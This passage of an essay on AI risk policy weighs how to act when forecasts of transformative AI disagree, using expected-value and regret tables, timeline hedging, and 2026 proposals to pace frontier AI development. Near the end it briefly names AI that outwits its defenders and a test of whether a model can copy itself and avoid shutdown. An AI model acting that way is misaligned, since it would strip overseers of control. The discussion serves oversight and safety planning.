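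This argument needs only a reasonable chance that AI will arrive soon, so it doesn't depend on settling the sceptic's doubts about timing. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. His case has also grown stronger since then, because AI forecasting now has standing panels and tournaments whose members still disagree by a factor of ten or more after months of debate. A sceptic who waits for them to reach a consensus may wait indefinitely.

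Karnofsky also thinks the best way to find a flaw in an argument is to publish it and let people attack it. When he and his colleagues first consulted AI researchers and economists, they couldn't state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it, so they wrote technical reports and commissioned outside reviews. The argument survived, but he accepts that the people best able to refute it may find it too silly to bother with. He expects more of them to engage if the idea becomes influential.

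Publishing Bio Anchors did help, because critics could see Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress and later compare it with the data. That is a reason to publicise an argument, which takes little effort, but it doesn't show that anyone should restrict AI before the critics have replied. Influential ideas also attract followers who repeat them without checking.

Karnofsky argues that waiting for consensus fails when it matters most. When he evaluated charities, people told him he would miss some of the best opportunities if he always demanded randomised trials. He suggests asking when a rule fails and how much one would want it to work in those cases. Someone who always waits for consensus can never be among the first to act on a new danger. To avoid that, Karnofsky is willing to run some risk of deluding himself.

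The same reasoning could justify responding to many false alarms. People who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth could also have said that consensus would come too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 such warnings is real and that responding always prevents the disaster. If each response does a thousandth as much harm as the disaster would, responding to all 20 does 2% of the harm it prevents. If each response does a tenth as much harm, the 20 responses together do twice as much harm as the disaster would.

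Karnofsky limits his claim to people who have investigated as far as is practical and found no flaw except the lack of consensus. That condition should rule out many false alarms, although enthusiasts judge for themselves whether they have investigated enough. His reasons justify investigation and precautions that require little sacrifice, but a precaution that requires a large sacrifice needs a better argument than the danger of waiting.

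### Planning for early and late arrival

In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord describes two mistakes that policymakers make when experts disagree about dates. Some choose whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Others wait for the uncertainty to resolve. Ord expects it to last until the events arrive, when only crude and hasty responses will be possible.

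He may be too pessimistic about waiting. In 2020 nobody knew whether algorithms would improve by 30% or 200% a year, and five years of data settled it. It makes sense to wait for a fact like that if the delay does little harm and leaves the same choices open. Waiting for everyone to agree on a date is much less likely to work.

Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and work on that case matters three times as much as work on late arrival. If each doubling of the people working on a case adds the same amount of benefit, the best plan divides people in proportion to probability times importance. The weights are 0.3 × 3 for early arrival and 0.7 × 1 for late, so about 56% of the people should prepare for early arrival, even though late arrival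 is more likely in this example.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on transformative AI arriving early instead of hedging. They may therefore neglect slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. But AI safety will probably get more attention later, so work done now may count for more.

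A policy designed for AI arriving at one date can also backfire if it arrives at another. American limits on chip exports to China make the most sense if AI arrives soon. Ord points out that if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry and may have moved ahead.

### When the disagreement matters

A precaution is worth taking if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

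p × r × L > c,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is the cost.

Suppose a precaution cuts the risk of a 1,000-unit loss by a tenth. If it costs 0.1 units, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1%, but if it costs 10 units, the risk must be above 10%.

| Estimate of the risk | Average loss prevented | Worth 0.1 units? | Worth 10 units? |
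| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 2%, as in LEAP | 2 | Yes | No |
| 6%, as in AIRO at launch | 6 | Yes | No |
| 25% | 25 | Yes | Yes |

People whose estimates differ fiftyfold can agree on the cheap precaution, and more research into the probability wouldn't change their decision. Research could be valuable for the expensive precaution. Suppose a government thinks 2% and 25% are equally likely to be the right estimate. The average is 13.5%, so it should take the precaution, for an average net gain of 3.5 units. If it could first find out which estimate was right, it would act only at 25%, gaining 15 units half the time, or 7.5 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 4 units.

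Forecasters argue mainly about p, the probability of the harm, but r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes, matters just as much. If the precaution removes only a hundredth of the risk, the cheap version is worth its cost only when p is above 1%, and the expensive version never is. Some precautions might increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would. In that case, a higher estimate of p is a stronger reason to reject them.

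In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also object that some people who use such a formula treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. Any probability above zero then outweighs everything else, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however doubtful his existence. Even without infinities, a 1% risk to billions of people can seem to justify stopping AI development, but anyone proposing this must also show that stopping would remove enough of the risk to be worth what people would lose.

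### Choosing what works under many models

Robust decision making is a way to choose a policy without first agreeing on a probability. Analysts list policies and several models of how the world might work, then calculate how each policy would do under each model. They look for a policy that does tolerably under every model, even if it isn't the best under any. They can compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one under a given model.

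CFG, a European think tank, identified 20 policy options that it expects to perform well in all five of its scenarios for advanced AI. The scenarios include an arms race between the United States and China, a market that a few companies dominate, and international cooperation.

An analyst still has to choose which models to include. If in one of them AI kills everybody unless governments ban it immediately, only a ban will look tolerable. Leaving that model out means judging it too unlikely to matter, so the method can't entirely avoid judgements of probability.

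Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to rely on probabilities of catastrophe. They favour policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call this approach resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Better computer security, for example, helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a rogue AI.

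One reader of their earlier essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high, and resilience may not pass that test. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), argues that controlling AI systems won't be enough unless their goals are safe too. It also opposes delaying preparations because a risk is speculative or not yet immediate. Computer security is worth improving in any case, but it won't protect against an AI that can outwit all the defenders.

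The two groups nevertheless agree on a good deal. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in *Asterisk*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The idea came from a two-day workshop where he and two of the others looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

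Forecasts of later AI progress differ by decades. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Both groups nevertheless accept that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so they want people to treat every AI system as possibly unsafe. They agree that current systems should not have independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want companies to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they want governments to hire people who understand the technology and can watch for a company secretly using AI to improve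 AI very quickly. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it lets defenders learn to use it.

Most of these measures resemble the precaution that costs 0.1 units, and the statement doesn't propose slowing AI down. The authors could all be wrong in the same way. They thought AI would probably still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful if the mathematical results of autumn 2026 count as such discoveries. But the policies they propose would make sense whether or not their forecasts are right.

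### Building the means to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. SiliconANGLE reports that they admitted it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress. Reece (2026) quotes their aim as "the option to buy time". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for preparations, not a slowdown now.

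The earlier numbers can show when preparing is better than slowing AI immediately. Suppose slowing AI is the precaution that costs 10 units and removes a tenth of the risk, and that a government that prepares first spends another 0.5 units building the means to do it. The table shows the regret for each policy.

| Policy | Regret if the risk is 2% | Regret if the risk is 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
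| Never slow down | 0 | 15 |
| Slow down now | 8 | 0 |
| Build the means, and slow down if evidence points to 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, but the evidence comes late and slowing down does half as much good | 0.5 | 13 |

If the evidence comes in time, first building the means to slow down is the robust choice. If it comes late, slowing down now has the smallest worst-case regret. The letter's approach therefore depends on the evidence coming in time, which Ord thinks is unlikely.

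Slowing down too early can also waste the time gained. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. He runs a company that a pause would have held back, so he isn't a neutral judge. His argument also doesn't apply to building the tools for pacing progress, which governments could have started on in 2023. Fortune (2026) reports the signatories' complaint that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so.

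To limit progress, companies first need to agree on how to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). *AI Development Speed Limits* (Under30CEO, 2026) explains that companies would agree not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Nobody has chosen the score yet, and Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

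Companies also need to be able to check on each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the difficulty. All the companies might be safer if they slowed down, but each has a reason not to do so alone. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer pause certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and that other developers be told. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access they have given so far falls short.

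Anthropic has begun to slow down without waiting for these tools. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. It also reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If that is right, governments have less time to build the tools, and the late warning in the table becomes more likely.

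A high estimate of the risk doesn't settle what to do about it. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things will go very badly with AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that careful developers can make the risk very small, and that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first if democracies stopped.

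Slowing American AI development may carry less risk of losing to China than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slowing the leaders would therefore slow the followers too. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer safety tests before release might leave the gap unchanged. These estimates rest on little evidence about how much the Chinese companies gain by copying.

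A slowdown is also hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. Rivals have little reason to match a slowdown they can't check, so this criticism supports the letter's request even if Anthropic has done what it says.

Governments have been slower. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of Congress in January. Amodei has suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders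 want to ban superintelligent AI. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders prefer flexible limits on how far such systems may surpass people. All three proposals require ways to measure what a model can do and check what companies are doing, so legislators could start paying for both before choosing among the proposals.

### What false alarms cost

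Slowing AI down could lead to deaths even if it makes AI safer. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If AI would save a million lives a year, to use an invented number, a slowdown that delayed this by six months would lead to 500,000 deaths. The catastrophe in the running example would kill at least 800 million people, so the slowdown would have to cut its probability by about 0.06 percentage points to save more lives than were lost to the delay. That is about an eighth of the risk for someone who puts it at 0.5%, but only about a 400th for someone who puts it at 25%.

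Warnings can also lose their effect. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, there is a 90% chance that none will happen, in which case many people will conclude that the warning was wrong. Ord fears that by 2035 people who warn about AI may have lost much of their influence because the changes they talked about haven't arrived. He advises them to be more wary of saying things that would discredit them if those changes come late. The Tech Trenches writer has already lost patience. He has heard the same warnings since 2019 and notes that the latest came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

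The damage from apparent false alarms could add up. Suppose a government would act on a well-founded warning 60% of the time, and each apparent false alarm reduces that chance by a quarter. After three, it would act only about 25% of the time. A campaign for an expensive slowdown that turns out to be premature could therefore make a necessary slowdown harder to achieve later.

People who warn about AI can reduce this danger by giving a probability and a deadline, and by announcing in advance what evidence would justify slowing down. For example, they could name a test of whether a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If no model has passed it by 2030, they should say so publicly and lower their estimates.
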